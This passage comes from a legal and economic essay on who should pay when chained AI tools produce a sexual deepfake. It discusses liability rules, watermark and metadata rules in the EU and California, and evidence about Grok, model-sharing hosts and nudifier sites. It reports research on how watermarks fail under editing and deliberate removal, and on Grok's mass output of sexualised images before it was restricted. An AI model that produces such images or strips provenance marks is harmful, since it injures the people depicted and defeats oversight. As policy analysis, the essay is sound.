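Neither clause affects the woman, who did not sign the contract. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive makes this explicit for claims under the Directive, and also forbids national law to cap what she can recover. If A were a small enterprise, Article 12(2) would let B's operator agree never to seek reimbursement from it for a defective software component, but the woman could still sue A. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of an AI system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

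If B's operator has agreed to indemnify A but is bankrupt, A pays 100 and recovers nothing. A would therefore be wise to ask for proof of insurance or a deposit before granting access, and would have a financial reason to look at what the app does. Contracts can also reward good practice. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims over the tools' output if they keep the built-in filters on.

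Successive use usually involves no such contract, and a licence for downloadable weights may bind only a person nobody can identify. An upstream provider that is liable for a modified model may therefore have no one to recover from.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes that developers and deployers of continuously deployed AI share a duty to correct unlawful output quickly, and that developers be barred from passing this duty down the chain by contract. This would stop a large provider from pushing the whole cost onto a small customer with no power to negotiate. But it could also prevent a sensible deal in which the company that controls the app's filters accepts the cost of their failures.

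### Paying for someone else's fault

Critics of joint and several liability complain that it makes whoever has money pay. If B's operator goes bankrupt in the example, A pays 100 despite having only 10% of the fault, and a claimant's lawyer has good reason to look for some small mistake by the richest company in the chain. A provider facing that risk may refuse to license its model even to honest start-ups if they lack expensive insurance. Many American states cut back joint and several liability from the 1980s onwards, largely because of such complaints.

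Someone has to bear the missing share, and if A does not, it falls on the woman, who did nothing wrong. A chose B's operator as a customer, took its money and could have asked for insurance, while she had no say in any of it. Several liability can also make it cheaper for a company to be careless. Suppose a better filter would have cost A 30 and prevented her whole loss of 100. Under several liability A expects to pay only 10, so it saves 20 by leaving the filter out. In a claim based on fault, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, however rich it is.

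That last point does not help under the Product Liability Directive, where a company can be liable without having been careless. The critics have a stronger case here, because A could test its model conscientiously and still have to pay for everything. The directive's supporters would say that a manufacturer can insure against defects and spread the cost over its customers. That argument is persuasive for a large provider but much less so for a small one.

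There is a little evidence on whether jurors find fault to reach a rich defendant's money. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, explaining liability rules with a threshold, including joint and several liability, rarely changed how jurors divided fault. The researchers recommend joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Their evidence only partly addresses the critics' concern, because they did not tell the jurors which defendants could afford to pay, whereas a real jury can usually guess that a model developer has more money than an app's anonymous operator.

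One compromise is to let the woman keep her right to the full 100 but make it easier for companies to limit what they finally pay. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* uses American toxic-waste cleanup law as a model and would require companies to prove that their contribution was smaller. This seems workable in embedded use, because both companies should have logs of the requests. It is much harder when C has moved a file between tools that share no records, unless the file itself holds some trace of its history.

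## Whether marks and records survive from one tool to the next

To divide the cost between A and the operator of B, a court has to know that both tools were used on the picture, but the woman in the invented case has only a file copied from platform D. Four kinds of trace might connect that file to a tool. Signed metadata and hidden watermarks travel with the picture, while fingerprints and server logs stay with the company whose tool made the picture.

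### What each kind of trace can prove

Signed metadata is a note inside the file about where the content came from. Many large companies follow a standard for it from an industry coalition called C2PA. A's software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The software then writes a statement such as "edited with A's tool at 14:05" and signs the hash and the statement with a secret key. Anyone can use A's public certificate to check that A signed the statement and that the picture has not changed since.

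If C then edits the portrait in a tool that follows the same standard, that tool adds its own signed statement and lists the portrait as an ingredient. The file shows both tools in order, so neither company could easily deny its part. A tool that ignores the standard will usually save a new picture with no metadata. Signed metadata therefore gives the best evidence about B only if B's operator cooperates, and the operator of an undressing app has good reason not to.

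A hidden watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Unlike metadata, it can survive a screenshot. Detection is probabilistic. Suppose A's watermark carries 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1. An unmarked picture will match about 50 of them by chance, and only about three unmarked pictures in ten million will match 75 or more. If B's alteration damages the pattern so that only 62 bits still match, a platform would have to accept 62 matches to detect it, and would then wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million unmarked pictures.

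Even a clear match can mislead people about which tool made a picture. If A's watermark survives in the woman's face, it shows that A's editor handled an earlier version, but somebody who runs A's detector on the fake nude could easily conclude that A made it.

Fingerprinting avoids the problem of damaged marks because nothing has to stay in the file. The company stores a compact description of each picture it produces and later compares suspect pictures with its records. Suppose the description has 64 values. A light crop might change five of them, and an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. If B's alteration changes 25, A's records will probably not connect the fake nude with the portrait. If B's operator kept fingerprints, they would identify the fake.

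Server logs can provide the most evidence, because they may record the account, the time, the uploaded photograph and the result. In embedded use, A's log shows that a request came from B's account and B's log shows that it came from C's, so together they link the image to the user. In successive use, neither log records the other company. The records could still be linked if A had kept a fingerprint of the portrait and B had kept C's upload, because a match would prove that the picture went from A to B. If B's operator runs the model on its own machines, the only logs are there. A court's disclosure order cannot produce logs that the defendant never kept.

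### The EU's rules for a chain

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers must mark output and make it detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. Deployers must label deepfakes under Article 50(4), and the European Commission's guidelines add that they cannot simply rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people looking at the picture would not see it.

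Neither paragraph requires anybody to keep a picture's history, and the guidelines confirm that a provider need not record a full chain of origins and modifications. In the variant, B's operator may rely on a mark that A's model adds, but it must still show that the mark meets the legal standard. Relying on A's mark is sensible because a second watermark would add cost and might damage the first. But an image from B's app could then carry a mark that leads only to A, and the woman would learn nothing about the app.

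The guidelines also exempt intermediate output in closed production workflows. A film studio that passes a clip through five AI tools has to mark only the final version. If somebody leaks the clip after the third tool, the leaked copy may lawfully have no mark. D could also remove every mark from C's upload without breaking Article 50, since the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

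Minor edits that need no mark include lightening a picture, sharpening it for clarity, and deleting or obscuring the background. In the invented case, C asked A for better light and a plain background, so A could probably return the portrait unmarked, and B would have no mark to preserve. Replacing a face or altering the shape of a body does require a mark, so B's operator has to add one. An upscaler that sharpened the fake nude afterwards would probably fall under the exception for minor edits.

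Under the guidelines, a required mark should show how the content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects a dissident who uses an AI tool to hide a witness's face, but it also means that even a perfect mark would identify B and not C.

Many AI-made files are lawfully unmarked because they were generated before marking was required. Nobody has to retroactively mark output produced before 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

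### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts finished in June 2026, is the main attempt to carry marks from one tool to the next. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with Article 50. Signatories must normally apply two layers of marking, signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Fingerprints and logs are optional, and the Code creates no general commitment to keep prompts.

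Under Measure 1.2, a signatory whose system transforms existing content into something new will "retain, and abstain from intentionally altering or removing, existing metadata markings". If both A and B's operator had signed, and A had marked the portrait, the fake nude should have carried A's metadata as well as B's.

The promise to retain metadata applies only as far as this is technically feasible and the system can recognise the metadata under open standards. Signatories may change metadata in good faith to keep it accurate after processing. The promise does not cover hidden watermarks, which are more likely than metadata to reach B. Signatories also promise not to offer tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks.

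The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which the same experts published in March, included an optional measure on the "provenance chain". It suggested that a provider's metadata distinguish the operation its own system performed from earlier ones. The final Code still encourages signatories to record the name of the system, the company, the time and the type of edit, but it no longer mentions this distinction.

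WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video, had asked for the opposite change in its comments on the second draft. It argued that the experts had made the whole chain optional because of a privacy risk that only part of the information creates. It wanted them to require information about tools, models and the order of operations, and to protect anything that could identify a person. This seems right, because a record that an editor changed the lighting before another tool changed the body would help a court a great deal and reveal nothing about C or the woman.

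### How marking by the model became voluntary

A watermark is hardest to avoid when the model itself produces it. If A published weights trained to leave a pattern in every picture, B's operator could not remove the pattern just by leaving out one step of the program. The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, expected model providers to do this, according to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*.

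By March the experts only encouraged model providers to build in watermarking. They explained that they had made measures beyond the AI Act's obligations voluntary. Article 50 of the Act does apply to systems, not models. The law firm Cooley points out in *EU AI Act* (2026) that this increases the burden on companies that build on other people's models, since they cannot assume that the models come with watermarking. The final Code kept the softer wording, which the law firm Slaughter and May calls a significant change from the first draft.

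WITNESS described the result as a gap that no downstream duty can close, because a private person using open weights has no obligation anywhere in the chain. It suggested that developers build marking in during training, that people who fine-tune a model preserve it where they can, and that sites hosting model files check for it. The experts' legal point is sound, but it concerns what a code under Article 50 may demand and does not show that marking by the model is impractical. Retraining can weaken such a mark, though, so even WITNESS's proposal would catch careless users of open models more often than determined ones.

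The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 103 signatories for the part of the Code that covers marking. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models. xAI, Stability AI and Alibaba are not on the list. Models from Stability AI and Alibaba accounted for large shares of the sexual deepfakes that Cui and colleagues collected from the forum they studied. Non-signatories that provide a system must still comply with Article 50, but they have not made the promise in Measure 1.2, and the Act has no equivalent rule.

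Even a surviving mark helps only someone who has the right detector. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) describes a demonstration tool that helps people find out whether an image came from Meta AI. Someone with an image of unknown origin might have to try one company's tool after another. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use. Google already works on marking with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

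### California's rule for licensors

California regulates downstream tools through their contracts with upstream providers. The state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers companies whose generative system has more than a million monthly users and is publicly accessible in California. The images, video and audio these systems generate must contain a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

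In California, a company that licenses such a system must require the licensee by contract to keep the system able to add the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it no longer can, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation from a covered company, and each day counts as a separate violation. The EU lets A keep supplying B after B's marks disappear, whereas California's revocation rule gives A a reason to respond when someone reports an unmarked image.

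The rule has less effect on the chains that are hardest to trace. In embedded use, B's operator might delete the metadata after the picture arrives, without changing A's system. On a literal reading, this does not modify the licensed system, although it has the same effect. In successive use, there is no licence to revoke. If B runs on downloaded weights, the developer can revoke the licence but cannot delete the copy.

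AB 853 deals with some of this from 1 January 2027. Websites that offer generative systems or their weights for download must not knowingly supply any that don't add lasting disclosures. Social networks and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for standard provenance data, tell users when it is present, and not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. The law would then require a platform like D to do what the EU only encourages. These duties start too late to help with most of the images in current lawsuits, and an operator outside the United States may ignore them.

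### How often marks survive

*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether watermarks survive when a second AI model alters a marked picture. It covers eleven watermarking methods and four kinds of alteration, in which a model regenerates the whole picture, edits all of it on instruction, repaints part of it, or turns it into a video. With most of the methods, the detector could no longer find the mark afterwards.

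The researchers found that AI editing affects a picture's fine detail much as blurring does, and many watermarks are hidden there. A new watermark they trained to withstand blurring survived editing better than the others. The "technically feasible" standard may therefore come to require more of providers than it does now. The eleven methods came from academic research, so the results do not show how well the private watermarks of large companies would survive editing.

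Those tests involved ordinary editing, whereas *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested deliberate removal by someone with no access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method. Even for the most resistant type of watermark tested, the detector could then recognise only 43% of marked images. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tried 22 types of alteration in 109 settings, and none of the audio watermarks survived them all. A cloned voice that reaches the victim by telephone has already gone through compression and a change of format.

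Tests of platforms measure whether viewers are told that media is AI-made, which is slightly different from whether its marks survive. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a single AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real, and it did so in the description. A larger audit that year by the publication *Indicator* covered 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on several platforms and found that about 30% received a correct label. A missing label does not show that the mark was gone, because a platform may have kept the metadata without checking it, or checked it and decided against a label. The difference matters for the woman because an unread mark in D's stored copy could still help her later.

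Many AI-generated pictures never had a mark. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025) and judged that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking. That was before Article 50 applied, and the figure has probably risen since, at least among companies that signed the Code.

These rates come from different image collections and use different definitions of success, so they should not be multiplied together. Better figures may take time. The Code acknowledges that there were no recognised benchmarks for marking when it appeared, and it lets signatories rely on documented internal tests that authorities can review. It also describes forensic detection, which looks for traces a model leaves without any deliberate mark, as too immature to meet the legal standard. Cui and colleagues used this kind of detector in their forum study.

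### What a missing mark proves

How much a missing mark proves depends heavily on where the picture came from. Suppose a regulator uses B's app to make 100 altered portraits, checks the files immediately and finds marks in only three. Nobody else has handled the files, so this is strong evidence that B's operator is breaking Article 50.

Suppose instead that someone copied the picture from D. Using invented figures, suppose also that A marks every portrait, that 40% of the marks survive B's alteration, and that half of those survive D's processing. Only 20% of the images that began in A's editor will then still carry A's mark. If the woman initially thought there was a 50% chance that A was involved, finding no mark should lower her estimate to about 44%. A court should not release A on evidence that weak, nor should it infer from the missing mark that A failed to add one.

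A mark that is present proves more than a missing one, but how much it proves depends on its type. Valid signed metadata shows that someone holding the company's key signed that exact file. This evidence is weaker if the system runs on users' own computers, because a signatory may be unable to keep the key secure there, as the Code accepts. People can also copy some watermarks onto pictures that the company never made, so the Code requires signatories to test for this. Even a genuine watermark shows only that A was somewhere in the chain, not whether A added the light or the nudity. To decide that, a court would need metadata that records the order of the steps, logs, or a comparison between the finished image and the portrait.

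Relying on marks to find defendants would also discourage marking, because a provider that marks everything carefully is easier to identify and sue than one that marks nothing and leaves the woman with no lead. Courts and regulators can reduce this advantage by treating a failure to mark as a breach in itself and by refusing to accept the absence of a company's mark as proof that it was not involved. Someone still has to suspect the company first, and with an undressing app that suspicion is more likely to come from a police search of the user's phone than from the file.

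## Which company or person could have prevented the harm

In the invented case, a complete record of the woman's picture would show that C sent it through B's app to A's model, but a court would still have to decide who should have stopped C.

### The cheapest avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents*, Calabresi argues that the law should minimise the sum of the harm accidents do and what people spend on preventing them. He would therefore place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because someone who has to pay for a harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm. If everybody could bargain easily, the choice would matter less, because whoever bore the loss could pay someone else to prevent it. The woman cannot bargain with A, B's operator or C, because she learns of them only after the picture exists.

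On a literal reading of the test, the answer is C, who could have avoided the harm at no cost by leaving the photograph alone. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more useful version, which looks for the party in the best position to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the comparison. C does not care about the woman's injury, and she cannot find C, so the threat of damages does little to deter C. The practical question is therefore who can best reduce the harm that users like C will otherwise cause.

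Under this test, responsibility can also fall on the victim, since she could have kept her photographs offline. Some schools in Australia and South Korea already let pupils remove their pictures from the yearbook, as Ding and colleagues report. But people give something up when they disappear from public view, and far too many would have to do so. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the sexual deepfakes in their forum study showed people who were not celebrities, and that one photograph is now enough to make one.

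### Precautions by two companies

Take the variant, where B's app runs on A's model, and suppose that the expected harm is 100. A can filter requests and finished pictures, which are among the safeguards in the EU's recital 12, and B's operator can check uploads before sending them on. These are the results, with invented figures:

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total |
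|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A's filter only | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| B's check only | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Both | 15 | 5 | 20 |

B's operator is the cheapest avoider, because its check costs half as much as A's filter and prevents more harm. But under a rule that made only B's operator take care, the cost of precautions plus the remaining harm would total 25. Adding A's filter would lower that total to 20, because the filter costs 10 and prevents another 15 of harm.

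In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), the economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that more than one party can help prevent. He looks for the combination of precautions with the lowest total cost and holds each party to its part. A negligence rule can achieve this if each company expects the other to be careful. If A dropped its filter while B kept checking, A would save 10 but face claims for the extra 15 of harm. If B's operator dropped its check, it would save 5, but the remaining harm would rise from 5 to 50.

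A contract could sometimes achieve the same result. Suppose the law made B's operator pay for all the harm, even if it had been careful. If it relied on its own check alone, its total cost would be 25. If it also paid A 12 to run the filter, its total cost would fall to 22, and A would make a profit of 2. Holding one company liable might then be enough, if B's operator could pay for the harm and wanted to obey the law. In successive use, neither company can buy precautions from the other, because they don't know that they share a customer.

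The conclusion that both companies should act depends on their controls catching different abusive requests. If A's filter missed half of all abusive requests at random, it would also miss half of the 20 that B's check lets through, leaving harm of 10 and a total of 25, no better than B's check alone. If A's filter caught only requests that B would have stopped anyway, the total would be 35 and A's money would be wasted. In embedded use, the two controls could plausibly catch different requests, since B's operator knows the user's history while A can spot the same trick across many apps. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the overlap.

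### When the cheapest avoider ignores the law

If B's operator ignores the law, A's filter is the only precaution left. It then prevents 50 of harm instead of 15, and the total of harm and precaution costs is 60 instead of 100. A seldom knows in advance which kind of customer it has. If 40% of A's customers ignore the law, the filter prevents 29 of harm on average, nearly three times its cost. A court that assumed every customer behaves properly would undervalue the filter, because it would count only 15 of harm prevented.

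The operator of an undressing app has good financial reasons to ignore a threat of damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do take too little care, because they can lose no more than their assets. If B's operator keeps only 4 in a shell company, it can lose at most 4, which is less than the 5 the check costs. Being hard to find has a similar effect. If victims can trace the operator in only one case out of 25, it can expect to pay only 4 for 100 of harm. Courts could in theory correct for the low chance of being caught by multiplying the damages, but that would not deter an operator with no money.

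Shavell argued in 1984 that there is reason to use safety rules as well as damages when injurers cannot pay or are likely to escape a lawsuit. The EU's ban on undressing apps is such a rule, since an authority can act before anyone is hurt. But if the authority cannot reach B's operator, it has to rely on A or on the other firms that keep B's app running.

### What xAI's restrictions on Grok changed

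Grok is the clearest evidence that a provider can quickly change the amount of abuse, because xAI controlled both the model and the X account that posted the pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million it believed Grok had made on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok would have made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

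The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone could plausibly put the true figure anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000.

The larger estimate depends heavily on what counts as sexualised. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) explains that CCDH included people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. That definition applies whether or not the person had agreed, and it covers many bikini pictures that the EU's ban would allow. The three *New York Times* reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

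A third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a single day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is roughly 160,000 a day, compared with 200,000 for the *Times* and 270,000 for CCDH. The three counts agree well, given how different their methods were.

On 8 January, X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. After further restrictions the following week, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Ding and colleagues use Grok as an example of how limiting one interface to a model leaves its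 other interfaces open.

The users were presumably much the same before and after 8 January, so the drop on X probably came from the change to the service. But nobody outside the company can say how many users moved to the app.

### Downloadable models after a host bans them

No company can restrict a model in the same way once people have its file. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how many such files imitate real people. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, and four in five were LoRA add-ons. Separately, the researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open-weight family, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict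 an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women.

These figures count tools, not victims. The researchers made no images themselves, and a downloaded file may produce thousands of pictures or none. The "Celebrity" tag also doesn't prove a sexual purpose. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the files "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai's rules then prohibited suggestive pictures of real people while allowing models of them, so uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual tags. The overall scale is credible because *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 221,304 files on Civitai, flagged 33,804 as made to copy a real person.

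A small group supplied most of these files. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the 34,439 models, and one account uploaded 975. A host could therefore remove a good part of the supply by reviewing its busiest uploaders. That would be much cheaper than building an image model that nobody can retrain, so the host is a strong candidate for cheapest avoider when the harm comes from a modified model.

Civitai's ban on models of real people in spring 2025 gives some evidence of what a host can achieve. Ding and colleagues cite a 404 Media report that users re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted a few months earlier, though users may have uploaded other copies elsewhere.

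Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight model-sharing sites for image models whose descriptions openly advertise uses that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947 by the end of May 2026, three-quarters of them for nudity or sex. The original site had banned about 12% of them, but people could still get those through an archive site that publishes no content rules. A wave of models reached that archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy. Only 935 of the descriptions advertised the likeness of a real person. Civitai's ban may explain the low number, but the search relied on keywords and may have missed some models, because Wang and colleagues found that some uploaders disguise their wording to avoid moderation.

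Committed abusers seem to rely on archives much more than that 12% implies. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, almost all the sexual models members shared came from a single archive, and the original hosts had deleted 63% of that archive's models at least once. A ban therefore does little to stop people who know where to look. It may stop many others, but neither study measured how many people gave up.

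*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that such people exist. The researchers analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in another section of the same anonymous forum, 4chan. Mentions of models and related tools rose briefly in July and August, after Civitai's ban, which the researchers suggest may have pushed sharing onto 4chan. But only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone to make an image got a response with one. The software probably missed some, since it labelled posts from text alone. Even so, many people who want such pictures seem unable to make them and may not find anyone who will. Removing an easy tool could prevent a good deal of harm by those people, even if experts replace the tool within a day.

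### Suppliers to undressing sites

An undressing site needs a host, a login system, advertising and a way to take payment. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports an audit of 85 undressing sites, based partly on their source code. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google's sign-on worked on 53. Indicator estimated that the sites were earning over $36 million. Its later article, *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, reports more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools since 10 September.

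These suppliers are easy to find and can afford to pay. They can also take precautions easily, since closing a login account takes almost no effort once someone has identified the site. California's AB 621 relies on this by giving suppliers 30 days to act after they receive evidence.

In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman discussed when the law should make third parties, which he called gatekeepers, responsible for preventing misconduct. One of his conditions was that they can prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Ordinary web hosts probably fail this test, since an operator can switch to another host. Payment companies seem more likely to meet it because there are few big card networks, but Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream processor withdrew. App stores may be best placed to prevent harm, at least from phone apps. Ding and colleagues cite a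 January 2026 report that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women, and both companies removed dozens after press coverage.

The best-studied case of a provider withdrawing service is that of MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. It shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had ended its service for good. A week earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines activity on three other forums after these two events. It compares each forum's deepfake section with a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections, chosen to match the deepfake section's activity before the events, and treats any later gap as the effect of the events.

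Activity rose on all three forums. One received 737 more deepfake posts a week and 111 more newly active contributors than its comparison predicted. 4chan's request section received about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% opened by asking for a sexual fake of someone. A third forum gained about 100 AI-generated posts a week, though activity in its sections for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly.

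The study cannot establish which event caused the increase, or whether either did. The rise on the first forum began in March, before both events. Users moving from MrDeepfakes probably don't account for all of the increase either, because earlier researchers had counted about 49,000 posts on that site over several years, an average of under 200 a week, which is far below the first forum's gain alone. Some of the rise probably reflects better and cheaper tools. The evidence shows that activity on these forums did not fall after the most notorious site closed, but the closure may still have helped, since total activity might have been higher without it.

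### Measuring whether safeguards reduce harm or move it

To test A's argument that C would have used another tool, researchers need to know how many refused users get the image elsewhere. Suppose A refuses 1,000 requests, each from a different person. If 300 of those people make the image with another tool, the filter has prevented 700 images. If 950 do, it has prevented 50. None of these studies measured how many refused users succeeded elsewhere.

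Comparing countries could help to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent. The Dutch court's order against Grok covers people living in the Netherlands, and the EU's ban now applies in all member states, while many other countries have no such rule. If the number of victims fell in countries with restrictions compared with similar countries without them, the safeguards would have reduced harm. If the number held steady while Grok's share of the images fell, users would have switched tools. Police reports are a poor measure because publicity about a new law makes more victims come forward. Repeated anonymous surveys, for example of teenagers, would be more reliable.

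Researchers could also track which models make the images. They could sample the same forums each month, before and after a provider tightened its rules, and run a detector like the one Cui and colleagues used. But Cui and colleagues did not trust the detector to identify the model behind photographs in which AI had changed only the clothed parts of the body, which is what undressing apps typically produce. Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects undressing apps to the models they run on, and most apps do not name their models.

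Testers could replace the invented 50, 80 and 95 with real figures by sending the same set of requests, using pictures of consenting adults, through A's filter, B's check and then both together. They would need to test the whole chain because Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can misuse models in combination even if each is safe on its own.

The number of images is an incomplete measure of harm. Grok posted its pictures publicly, often where the woman pictured and her followers would see them. If the same user later made the same picture in a private app and showed it to nobody, the count would be the same but the harm would be much smaller. Studies should record how many people saw each picture and whether the victim knew about it.

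The companies hold much of the data. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, reports that X blocked research by the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the network. A provider that says refused users would have gone elsewhere can check its logs for how many came back with a reworded request or closed their accounts, while the woman cannot. A court could reasonably make the provider prove its claim. The court should also be wary of accepting that claim from one company at a time, because if ten similar apps could each escape liability by pointing to the other nine, none would have any reason to install a filter.
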